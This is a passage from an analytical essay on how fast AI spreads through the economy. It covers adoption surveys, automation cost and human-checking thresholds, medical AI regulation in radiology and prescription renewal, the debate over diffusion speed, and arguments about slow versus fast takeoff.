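American law punishes misleading statements to investors, so companies have some reason to be truthful in these reports. But the scores partly measure what companies choose to write about. For example, Yu and colleagues placed the payments company Fiserv in the middle column, "pilot", because it did not describe a financial effect, even though it already used AI against fraud. Banks may therefore use AI more than their scores suggest. The sample also includes only 13 banks.

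Profit is a much stricter test than use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of AI-using organisations that were extending it across the business rose from 38% to 44%. These figures are respondents' opinions about their employers. The share reporting any effect on profit could also stay flat while gains grew at firms that already had some, but the share reporting a large effect was flat too, at about 6%.

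One explanation is that firms pay for the change before they benefit from it. Among the technology companies that Yu and colleagues studied, profit margins averaged 14.4% at the lowest score, 12.4% in the middle and 17.4% at the top. We would expect this dip and recovery if reorganising were expensive, as it was for AT&T. The evidence is weak, though, because companies that were already very profitable could more easily afford to put AI everywhere.

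### A camera for the bakery

Setup costs inside a firm work much like the cost of opening a city to robotaxis. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated these costs for computer vision, software that interprets images. In a US government database of job tasks, they found 414 that such software might do, from checking luggage to inspecting parts. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of an equally accurate system, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

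Their example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that recognised spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. In their main estimate, the engineering alone costs $1.765 million at the start and about $243,000 a year afterwards. The number of bakers at which the system breaks even is

n = C / (w × v × A)

- C is the engineering cost over the system's five-year life, about $2.87 million in today's money.
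- w is a baker's yearly pay and v is the share of it that goes on the task, so w × v is $2,880.
- A is the value today of $1 a year for five years, which is $4.55 at their discount rate of 5%.

A bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even on the system, before any spending on data or computing. Svanberg and colleagues also considered a minimal version with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. By the same arithmetic, that version would still need about 55 bakers.

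One study found that, across the economy, firms would save money by automating vision tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for such work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. This would explain why big companies lead in AI adoption in the Census figures.

The model predicts gradual replacement because the amount worth spending on automation varies so much between firms. It ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to $100 million for others, so each time system costs halve, only a little more work becomes worth automating. If costs fell by half every year, machines would replace 6 to 8% of vision work, measured by wages, in the years of fastest change. For comparison, about 11% of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019 in the ordinary course of business. If costs fell by only 10% a year,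 more than half of the vision work would still be cheaper for people to do in 2042.

Adoption might be less gradual at first. The 23% was already worth automating when Svanberg and colleagues made their estimate, so it is a deployment overhang. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by members of the team, describes a disruptive first phase, followed by a slower one in which each new use has to wait for costs to fall.

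The prediction of gradual change depends heavily on each firm paying for its own system. Svanberg and colleagues found that 88% of wages for vision tasks would be worth automating if one system could do each task for the whole country. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated model and estimates the share at 10.8% when each firm builds its own system and 96.7% when firms in the same narrow industry share one. Sharing would therefore remove a cost barrier for thousands of firms at once.

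Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would soon share AI systems. Firms guard their data, salespeople have to win customers one by one, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound scans. These objections look weaker now than they did in early 2024, since a baker can show a general chatbot a photograph of strawberries without training a system. The engineering is getting cheaper too. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. But cheaper engineering alone would not greatly increase the share worth automating. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed an 80% cut in engineering costs, that share rose to 33% at most.

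Even when someone else has built the AI tools, somebody at each hospital still has to make them work together. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest scan for which one AI tool writes into the hospital's image archive, a second posts a score to its own list, and a third needs a separate login.

### When nobody has to check

A system that is nearly always right may save little work if a person still has to check everything it does. Suppose a clerk handles a case for $5. An AI system does it for 10 cents, checking its answer costs $4, and a mistake that no one catches costs $1,000. Assume for simplicity that people make no mistakes of their own and catch every mistake the system makes when they check it.

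| Accuracy | Mistakes in 100,000 cases | Cost per case, all checked | Cost per case, none checked | Staff time saved by the cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | $4.10 | $10.10 | 20% |
| 99.5% | 500 | $4.10 | $5.10 | 20% |
| 99.9% | 100 | $4.10 | $1.10 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 10 | $4.10 | $0.20 | 100% |

At 99%, the firm keeps a checker on every case and saves 18% of its costs. At 99.99% it needs no checker and saves 96%. Accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. (The change is larger than it sounds, because the system now makes a hundredth as many mistakes. If mistakes halved every year, getting there would take between six and seven years.)

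The firm would stop checking at 99.6%, where the expected cost of a mistake equals the cost of a check. Its spending would not jump at that point because both methods cost the same, but staff time would drop suddenly because the checkers' work would end. If a regulator required 99.99% before firms could stop checking, the financial savings would also jump, from 18% to 96% on the day the system passed. Removing the safety driver from a robotaxi is a step of this kind.

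Sectors reach this point at different times because their mistakes cost different amounts. Checking stops being worthwhile at an accuracy of

1 − c/L

where c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of a mistake. With a $4 check, a clumsy line in an advert that costs $10 gives a threshold of 60%. A missed tumour that costs $1 million gives one of 99.9996%. If accuracy started at the lower figure and mistakes halved every year, reaching the higher one would take almost 17 years. Each job could therefore lose its checkers suddenly while the economy as a whole changed slowly.

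Li and colleagues think even individual tasks will change smoothly. In their model, AI removes some of the uncertainty in a task and people deal with the rest. The share of labour saved is

r = (H₀ − H) / (H₀ − H*)

- H₀ is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the case.
- H is the uncertainty that remains after the AI has done its part.
- H* is the uncertainty that the job can tolerate.

For a task with 500 possible answers, such as identifying an animal's species, a small model saves 35% of the labour and a medium-sized one saves 75%. Near-perfect accuracy costs far more than good accuracy, so firms often do best to choose a less accurate system. When each firm builds its own system, full automation is worthwhile only for tasks that account for 2.4% of the wages at stake.

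The two pictures differ on whether anyone can tell which of a system's answers are doubtful. If a system can pick out the 5% of cases that contain nearly all of its mistakes, people can check those and leave the rest. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a trial with 80,000 women, they used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

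Checking only some cases is harder when mistakes are difficult to predict. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as "jagged", since leading systems could answer expert science questions but still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. If a system sometimes gets easy cases wrong, a firm can't safely stop checking them. Tasks with such unpredictable mistakes are the most likely to have people checking every case for years, until firms remove all the checks at once.

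### Programmers and radiologists

Software development has few of these obstacles. Nobody needs a licence to write a program, and a company can usually decide for itself whether to use AI. Automated tests catch many mistakes within seconds, which makes checking cheap, and programmers can often undo a bad change before it does much harm. In the McKinsey survey, about a fifth of respondents said their organisation was already using coding agents on a large scale, rising to 31% at big companies. (Software for aircraft or pacemakers has to satisfy regulators and is a different matter.)

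Radiology looked at least as promising, because the images were already digital and the work seemed to consist of recognising patterns. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten.

Regulators have authorised many AI products for radiology, but use has grown more slowly. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about 1,250 devices on its list of authorised AI devices, about 950 of them for radiology. In surveys by the European Society of Radiology, the share of radiologists using AI rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. Only about 2% of those invited answered the 2024 survey, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, so the true figure may well be lower.

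Payment explains part of the gap between the medical AI devices available and how much they are used. An American hospital that buys an AI tool often can't charge anyone extra for using it. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2023) searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for medical AI. They found about 67,000 claims for a tool that assesses heart disease from scans, about 15,000 for one that detects diabetic eye disease, and very few for anything else. Insurance claims don't include tools that hospitals pay for out of their own budgets, but the data company MedScout has more recently concluded that payment determines which imaging tools spread widely, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

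Liability keeps AI from replacing radiologists. Most tools look for one kind of problem, such as a bleed in the brain, while the radiologist signs a report on the whole scan and may be sued over anything it misses. The tool's findings therefore give the radiologist one more thing to check. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which findings are false (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)).

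Tools that save radiologists time without making the diagnosis may spread faster than tools that make it. Rad AI, whose software helps write reports, expects to reach 20% of the American market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). This is the company's own projection, but its choice of product makes sense because the software adds no extra check. Radiologists already read each report before signing it.

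Meanwhile, demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 article that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36% over that period, so the real increase was about 9%. MedScout still finds a shortage, and says hospitals buy AI to get through more scans with the staff they have.

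AI may not have caused this demand. Doctors have been ordering more scans for decades, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise examinations. The figures show that demand for radiologists can rise even when many devices expected to replace them have been authorised, but they don't show what would happen if a hospital could legally send out reports that no radiologist had read.

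### Letting AI do a doctor's task

A few regulators have let AI make a medical decision without a doctor checking it. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In its main trial of 900 patients, it detected the eye disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't.

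That is far below 99.99%, but it was good enough because many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, so the alternative was often no test. A mistake also does less harm when the patient will be tested again the following year. The required accuracy therefore depends on both how bad a mistake would be and what would happen without the machine.

The FDA had removed one barrier to this kind of test, but payment and setup barriers remained, and use did not jump. Wu and colleagues found 15,000 claims for it, while more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Doctors had no standard billing code for the test until 2021, and each clinic needed a special camera and someone to operate it.

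Utah went further in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A state office created in 2024 can suspend rules temporarily for AI experiments, which meant that the legislature did not have to rewrite the licensing law. The limits were fairly tight:

- The system could only renew existing prescriptions, for about 190 common drugs.
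- Painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections were off the list.
- Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system worked alone.
- It had to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.
- The company carried malpractice insurance for the system's decisions.

Doctronic charged $4 for a prescription renewal. That fee would barely cover a doctor's time if the doctor spent even a few minutes checking each renewal, so the business makes sense only if doctors stop checking each one.

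The company's main evidence came from before the launch, when its system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The system may do better on renewals, because renewing an old prescription is easier than treating a new illness, and a disagreement isn't always the system's mistake. But the trial period is too short to show that it is extremely reliable. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. (As a rule of thumb, N cases without an error rule out error rates above roughly 3/N.) Showing that the system makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 renewals would take about 30,000 renewals without an error.

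Those renewals would have to happen somewhere, which is an argument for trials like Utah's.

### Merely slow, or held back?

Light and deep use should both grow steadily in a sector where adoption is merely slow, while in a sector held below a threshold, supervised use should be common and unsupervised use rare. Neither pattern is conclusive, because supervised use also comes first in sectors that change gradually.

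AI adoption looks gradual in software and ordinary office work, though it is moving fast in software. Firms add AI to one function at a time and mostly use it to assist staff, and no single rule prevents wider use. Sales and marketing is the most common use in the Census Bureau's working paper, which may be because mistakes there do little harm.

Setup cost seems to hold back small shops and bakeries. It could stop being a barrier for many of them within a few years if general models can do their work without customisation. Even then, use would probably rise gradually over several years, because millions of owners would have to hear about the product, try it and fit it into their day. In May 2026, less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI, and growth among the smallest firms has since slowed.

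Reading scans and prescribing drugs are the clearest cases of work where AI adoption is held below a threshold. Hospitals already have the images, many have some of the software, and the shortage of radiologists gives them a reason to use it more. They mostly lack permission to leave the doctor out, an insurer willing to cover the risk, and someone to pay for the result. The FDA, fifty state licensing systems, malpractice insurers and health insurers control different barriers, so the barriers will probably fall at different times. If Medicare agreed to pay for scans that no doctor had read, it could move a large part of the market at once, as its telehealth waiver did. But hospitals could respond quickly only where the other barriers had already gone.

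Nearly all banks in the sample of listed companies use AI in some products or processes, but almost none report going further. Regulators and the consequences of mistakes may be holding them back, or they may simply be partway along a normal adoption curve.

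## Does more capable AI spread faster?

A hospital that owns good radiology software but still pays a person to read every scan lacks the permission, insurance and payment it needs to rely on the software alone. A small bakery may have no camera because the engineering is too expensive. Better AI would probably help the bakery more than the hospital. Disagreement about how fast AI would spread if it could do most of a remote worker's job is mainly about whether the wider economy is more like the hospital or the bakery.

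### Why the delays might last

In April 2025 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A new capability has no economic effect until someone builds a product on it, people take up the product, and organisations change to suit it.
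2. Where mistakes are costly, developers have to learn from real use, and they can expand that use only as fast as safety allows. A chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed two decades on the road.
3. Elsewhere, people have to change their habits. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each one has to work out separately what AI can do for it.
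4. These limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them.
5. AI will therefore spread about as slowly as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did.

Their best example of the second step is a tool that the medical-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

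Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old, and they give safety as a major reason. But newer methods may not predict behaviour much better. In a 2017 contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, 160 research teams could barely beat a simple formula with four inputs.

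For the third step, they point out that most Americans who used generative AI in August 2024 used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a survey of AI researchers probably reflects the wording of the questions more than diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It says that the second also requires deployment, which would suggest a long delay, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations.

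### Answers to the critics

The essay drew a long reply from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He was surprised that the essay had so little about AI that speeds up its own improvement.

In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-improvement would not change much, because an AI system cannot get past external limits by improving its own design. They pointed out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

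They also argued that ChatGPT's first 100 million users were not evidence of fast diffusion, because those users were curious people trying a much-discussed product, and a year later the number had apparently only doubled. This is a fair point about the first two months, but growth did not stay slow. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

They are more convincing when they distinguish having access to AI from using it for serious work. Most American doctors in a 2024 survey used AI for something, often transcribing notes. But the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

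Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about how fast AI will spread is partly a recommendation, since they want laws and professional rules to keep people in charge of important decisions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes their thesis as a prediction that there is no quick route to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. If people stop supervising it, AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if they are right about the technology.

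Their argument does not cover harmful uses. As they acknowledged in May 2026, someone attacking a computer system does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

### Skipping the weaker models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the work of integrating AI could itself cause a jump in what firms gain from it. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he agreed that firms would need to do a great deal of work to get value from the models of the next few years. But by about 2027 he expected something like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software and can work alone for weeks. If it arrived before firms had finished integrating weaker models, they would gain little at first and then a lot at once.

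Suppose that integrating a weaker model takes s₁ years, the drop-in worker arrives after w years, and setting it up takes s₂ years. A firm that waits will finish first if

w + s₂ < s₁

If the weaker model takes three years to integrate, and the drop-in worker arrives in two years and takes three months to set up, a firm that waits will be ready nine months before one that starts immediately. Thousands of firms might then start using AI within a few months of each other, because they were all waiting for the same product.

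If the drop-in worker is five years away, a firm that waits for it ends up more than two years behind. Nobody knows in advance when it will arrive, so many firms will start early, which makes the jump smaller. Firms also get some benefit while they are integrating a weaker model. Aschenbrenner expected only a "somewhat discontinuous" rise in value, and acknowledged that regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

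### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that diffusion explains much of the delay. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and it is hard to tell who will be good. Patel argues that an AI worker should be much easier to take on, because a firm that has tested one copy can start as many more as it likes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He reasons that firms would be spending trillions on AI if it could do the same work, but that the AI companies' revenue was 10,000 times too small.

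The gap was smaller than that. Anthropic's revenue reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's was larger, so their combined revenue was roughly a thousandth of $30 trillion. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's ability. If competition pushed the price of an hour's work down to a few cents, AI could replace much labour while generating little revenue.

Outsourcing is a better test of the idea that firms quickly take on any capable worker who costs less. Western firms have been able to hire good programmers in India at much lower wages for decades, but India's software exports took about thirty years to grow from almost nothing to around $200 billion a year. Part of that time went into training programmers and building communications links, which AI would not need, but firms also had to learn which work they could send abroad.

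In an interview on 13 February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people use slow diffusion to excuse what AI models can't do. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises this position as "diffusion is cope". Amodei disagreed, saying that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, and that selling to a large company still takes several steps. Start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, months before big companies, where lawyers, security staff and budget holders all have to agree.

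Amodei has an interest in saying that his models are good and his customers are slow to adopt them, but his spending is consistent with that claim. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a company could go bankrupt if its growth forecasts are off by just a year.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also makes a more general objection to *AI as Normal Technology*. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Adoption that follows an S-curve starts slowly whether the fast middle phase lasts three years or thirty.

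### Which barriers would better AI remove?

The two sides sometimes describe the same obstacle differently. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a firm's unwritten knowledge as a limit on diffusion. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* discusses Patel's earlier argument that AI cannot replace most office workers because it does not keep learning on the job as they do. If it did, it could pick up that unwritten knowledge too.

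More capable AI should remove an obstacle to adoption if a capable new employee could overcome it. New employees learn unwritten routines, put up with clumsy software and ask colleagues what they want, and AI that can't do these things lacks an ability. A new employee can't change a traffic law or build a depot, so better AI probably won't remove those obstacles. The comparison fails where the employee's legal status matters, since a new radiologist brings a licence and can be sued.

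| Barrier | Likely effect of more capable AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting AI to a firm's systems | Shrinks | An agent uses the same screens as the staff |
| Unwritten knowledge | Shrinks if AI can learn on the job | How a firm handles an awkward customer |
| Training staff | Shrinks | People give instructions in ordinary language |
| Checking the results | Shrinks, and may end suddenly | A clerk's cases, once mistakes are rare enough |
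| Permits and licences | Little direct effect | New York's one-hand rule for drivers |
| Liability | Little direct effect | A radiologist signs the report |
| Physical construction | Little direct effect | Depots and chargers for robotaxis |
| Public consent | Could shrink or grow | Professional drivers who fear for their jobs |

Better AI can affect permits indirectly, because a safer system gives regulators better evidence, though that evidence takes time to collect. Greater ability can also make regulators more cautious, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, because a technology that improves faster could do more damage.

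The time a sector needs to adopt AI is then approximately

T = E/k + F

where E is the time needed for work that better AI speeds up, k is how many times faster that work becomes, and F is the time needed for everything else.

More capable AI can widen the relative gap between sectors' adoption times even if it speeds up integration equally in all of them. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to integrate a system and 24 months for approvals, while an office needs 18 months and 3 months. If AI makes integration ten times faster but approvals take as long as before, the hospital's total falls from 48 months to about 26, and the office's falls from 21 months to about 5. The hospital then takes more than five times as long as the office, up from a little over twice as long.

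Faster integration also narrows the gap between early and late adopters in the same sector. If setup takes between six months and six years, making it ten times faster would reduce that range to between about three weeks and seven months. In a sector where firms don't have to wait for permits, a single good release could then reach most willing firms within a year. This is the most plausible way for better AI to cause a jump in adoption without a change in the law.

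### Would the holdouts give way together?

Competition might force slow firms to adopt AI. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did, could out-compete everyone else. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) considers a similar idea in response to the trading firm Citadel Securities, which had argued that people and institutions adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the replacement of old firms by new ones, so AI could spread even if slow firms never change their habits.

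Replacement is not very quick, though. Just under a tenth of American firms close in an ordinary year. At 8% a year, replacing half of them would take about eight years. Most firms that close are small and young, so large established ones last longer. AI would have to raise the closure rate several times before replacement alone could make AI's spread look sudden.

Competition also pushes organizations to adopt AI only where customers can switch to a rival that uses it. A software company that refuses to use AI can lose business to one on another continent that does. But a New York taxi company cannot lose passengers to Waymo while state law keeps Waymo out, and no rival hospital can legally report scan results without a doctor reading the scans.

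Countries can also resist a technology for a long time, as the EU has with genetically engineered crops despite competition from American farmers. Online services are harder to keep out, as Italy found when it tried to block ChatGPT.

Managers may act at the same time because they share an expectation, before any competitor has shown results. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had already made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI they had put in place. Some of the first group were probably using AI to justify cuts they wanted anyway, but the figures still suggest that jobs could disappear in many firms at once before AI is doing the work.

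### From release to use

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are the slowest recent example of adoption, and their slow uptake appears to support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users used such models on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by O'Reilly. Narayanan took this as proof that the real bottleneck is changing habits and learning new skills.

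What happened next points to a simpler explanation. Until August 2025, people had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. GPT-5 then began choosing for them, and within days Altman reported daily use of 7% among free users and 24% among paying ones. Users had not learned anything new in that time. A small obstacle had held back hundreds of millions of people, and one company removed it for all of them at once. (Narayanan and Kapoor count the change as a success for better products, which is also fair.)

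Coding agents are the best test of whether adoption follows ability. Willison (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". Claude Code had been on general release since May 2025. By the middle of 2026, little more than a year after that release and well under a year after the improvement Karpathy described, about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation was using coding agents on a large scale.

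It is less clear that the time from release to business use has shortened. In McKinsey's 2023 survey, a third of respondents said their organisation regularly used generative AI in at least one function, only about five months after ChatGPT came out. Large-scale use of an agent is a bigger commitment than regular use of a chatbot, so the two figures don't show that adoption has slowed either. A proper comparison would follow the same firms and apply the same definition of use to each new product.

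Even fast adoption may have a modest effect. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich: people decide what to build, then write it, then check it and answer for it. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If writing code takes up a share s of the work and becomes eight times faster, output rises to

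1 / (1 − s + s/8)

times its old level. A 30% rise implies that s is about 26%. That is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. With the same share, even instant coding would raise output by only about 36%.

Lines of code are a crude measure, because agents can write long programs where short ones would do. In another data set, developers saved only 44% of the code that agents produced. The models have also improved since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in June 2026.

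Narayanan and Kapoor think people will continue to decide what to build and check that it works, because whenever AI can make one kind of decision, people move on to harder ones, and because society can insist that a person remains responsible. But a good new engineer can do both tasks, so they depend at least partly on abilities that AI could acquire. Responsibility is different, because it depends on law and contracts.

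Firms' own explanations don't settle whether more capable AI spreads faster. Microsoft's *AI at Work* cites Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as arguing that the main bottleneck is IT rules, cautious procedures and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. But Microsoft sells AI to firms, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that don't blame the product.

Small businesses tend to say that AI does not apply to their work. This was the most common reason American firms gave when Census Bureau researchers asked them in early 2024 why they were not using it. Some of those owners were right about the AI available then, and others had probably never looked. In Eurostat's surveys, European firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often said they lacked the expertise.

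Better AI could reduce a shortage of expertise by doing more of the setup itself. So far, AI companies have partly met the need with people. OpenAI sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere, where they have helped farmers get AI advice on spraying pesticides. If these teams shrink while the number of customers grows, AI has probably started to do the setup itself.

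## What does the pace of deployment imply about takeoff speed?

If barriers to AI fall gradually, economic growth should speed up for some years before AI transforms the world, giving people time to react. Christiano made this expectation testable in a 2018 essay by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be much faster than any growth the world economy has had.

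### Nineteen percent a year

An economy that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. Christiano expects growth to pass through intermediate rates as it accelerates, including a doubling of output over eight years before one over two years.

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
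| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff, mainly because he thought that someone would probably build a slightly less powerful AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and that the weaker one would have nearly as large an effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his slow version a 69% chance. If takeoff is slow, governments could watch weaker systems go wrong and respond, while in a fast one researchers would need safety methods ready beforehand.

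A smooth curve can still fail Christiano's test. The discussion in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by g every year. The economy first doubles within a year once AI output reaches

1 / (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. By then total output has roughly doubled, with nearly all of the increase in the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Total output has barely risen by then, so the takeoff is fast even though AI output grew at a steady rate.

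Barriers to deployment can turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. Suppose AI could produce 1/27 as much as people do in the first year, then 1/9, 1/3, 1 and 3 times as much in the following years. If firms use it as it arrives, growth is just slow enough to count as a slow takeoff. If governments instead hold its use at the first year's level until the last year and then lift every restriction, total output could rise from 1.04 to 4 times what people produce alone as fast as firms could set up the systems, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

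Setup times could still make this a slow takeoff. If firms needed three years on average, as in the worked example, output would rise by about 80% in the first year after the restrictions ended, even if AI improved no further. Output would take about 16 months to double and would never double within one year. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, though most people living through it would find it fast.

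### Would anyone allow it?

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in the 2021 debate. He expects regulation to hold back weaker AI, so he thinks output will stay close to its usual path until some AI no longer needs anyone's permission. In his example, the company that builds a world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true driverless car, but regulators would approve the car too late for it to add anything to output.

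He thinks much of the economy works like this. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time overall, because approval takes far longer. Driverless cars that handle 99% of situations could be useful in a new city that allowed no other cars, but he doubts anyone could get permission to build the city. World output is also the sum of many products, each with its own bottlenecks, so a large improvement in one product hardly changes the total.

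Christiano answered that there is plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and power lines. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky pointed out that every developed country rejects open borders. He argued that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision", as if they had coordinated.

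In the threshold model's terms, they disagree about how correlated the thresholds are. Suppose each of twenty governments has an 80% chance of refusing to let AI transform its industry. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refuse is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If a single shared cause decides for all of them, it is 80%. In an even mixture of the two cases, which gives a correlation of 0.5, it is 41%. A moderate correlation made little difference to the busiest year of adoption in the earlier example, but it makes a large difference to the chance that at least one government allows the transformation.

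One willing country may not be enough to meet Christiano's test, though, because the test is about world output. The table shows how fast the willing part of the world would have to grow for world output to double in four years if the rest grew by 3% a year.

| Share of world output free to use AI | Growth it would need per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 108% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 19% |

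A country with 5% of world output would have to more than double its output every year, which would be a fast takeoff within that country during a slow takeoff worldwide. A country the size of the United States or China could grow more slowly, but it would still have to grow faster than any large economy ever has. The same figures apply to industries, if "free to use AI" means industries that regulators leave alone. But they probably understate the growth an industry would need, because very rapid expansion lowers its prices, so each unit it produces counts for less in output.

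American states have disagreed about driverless cars for years, and so have countries, which supports Christiano's view that jurisdictions differ. Immigration supports Yudkowsky's view, since rich countries have kept similar restrictions for generations despite the very large economic gains that many economists expect from relaxing them. Opposition to AI that replaces workers might resemble opposition to immigration more than opposition to driverless cars, because voters in every country would fear for the same kinds of jobs.

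In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They thought such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. The main questions they left open included how strongly governments would respond.

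Regulation could slow growth by limiting either the development of AI or its use. Limits on development would delay the technology itself, but if only use were restricted, AI would keep improving and the overhang of unused capability would grow. A government that restricted only use to make the transition gradual might therefore get a more sudden one if it later had to lift the restrictions.

### Why research matters more than taxis

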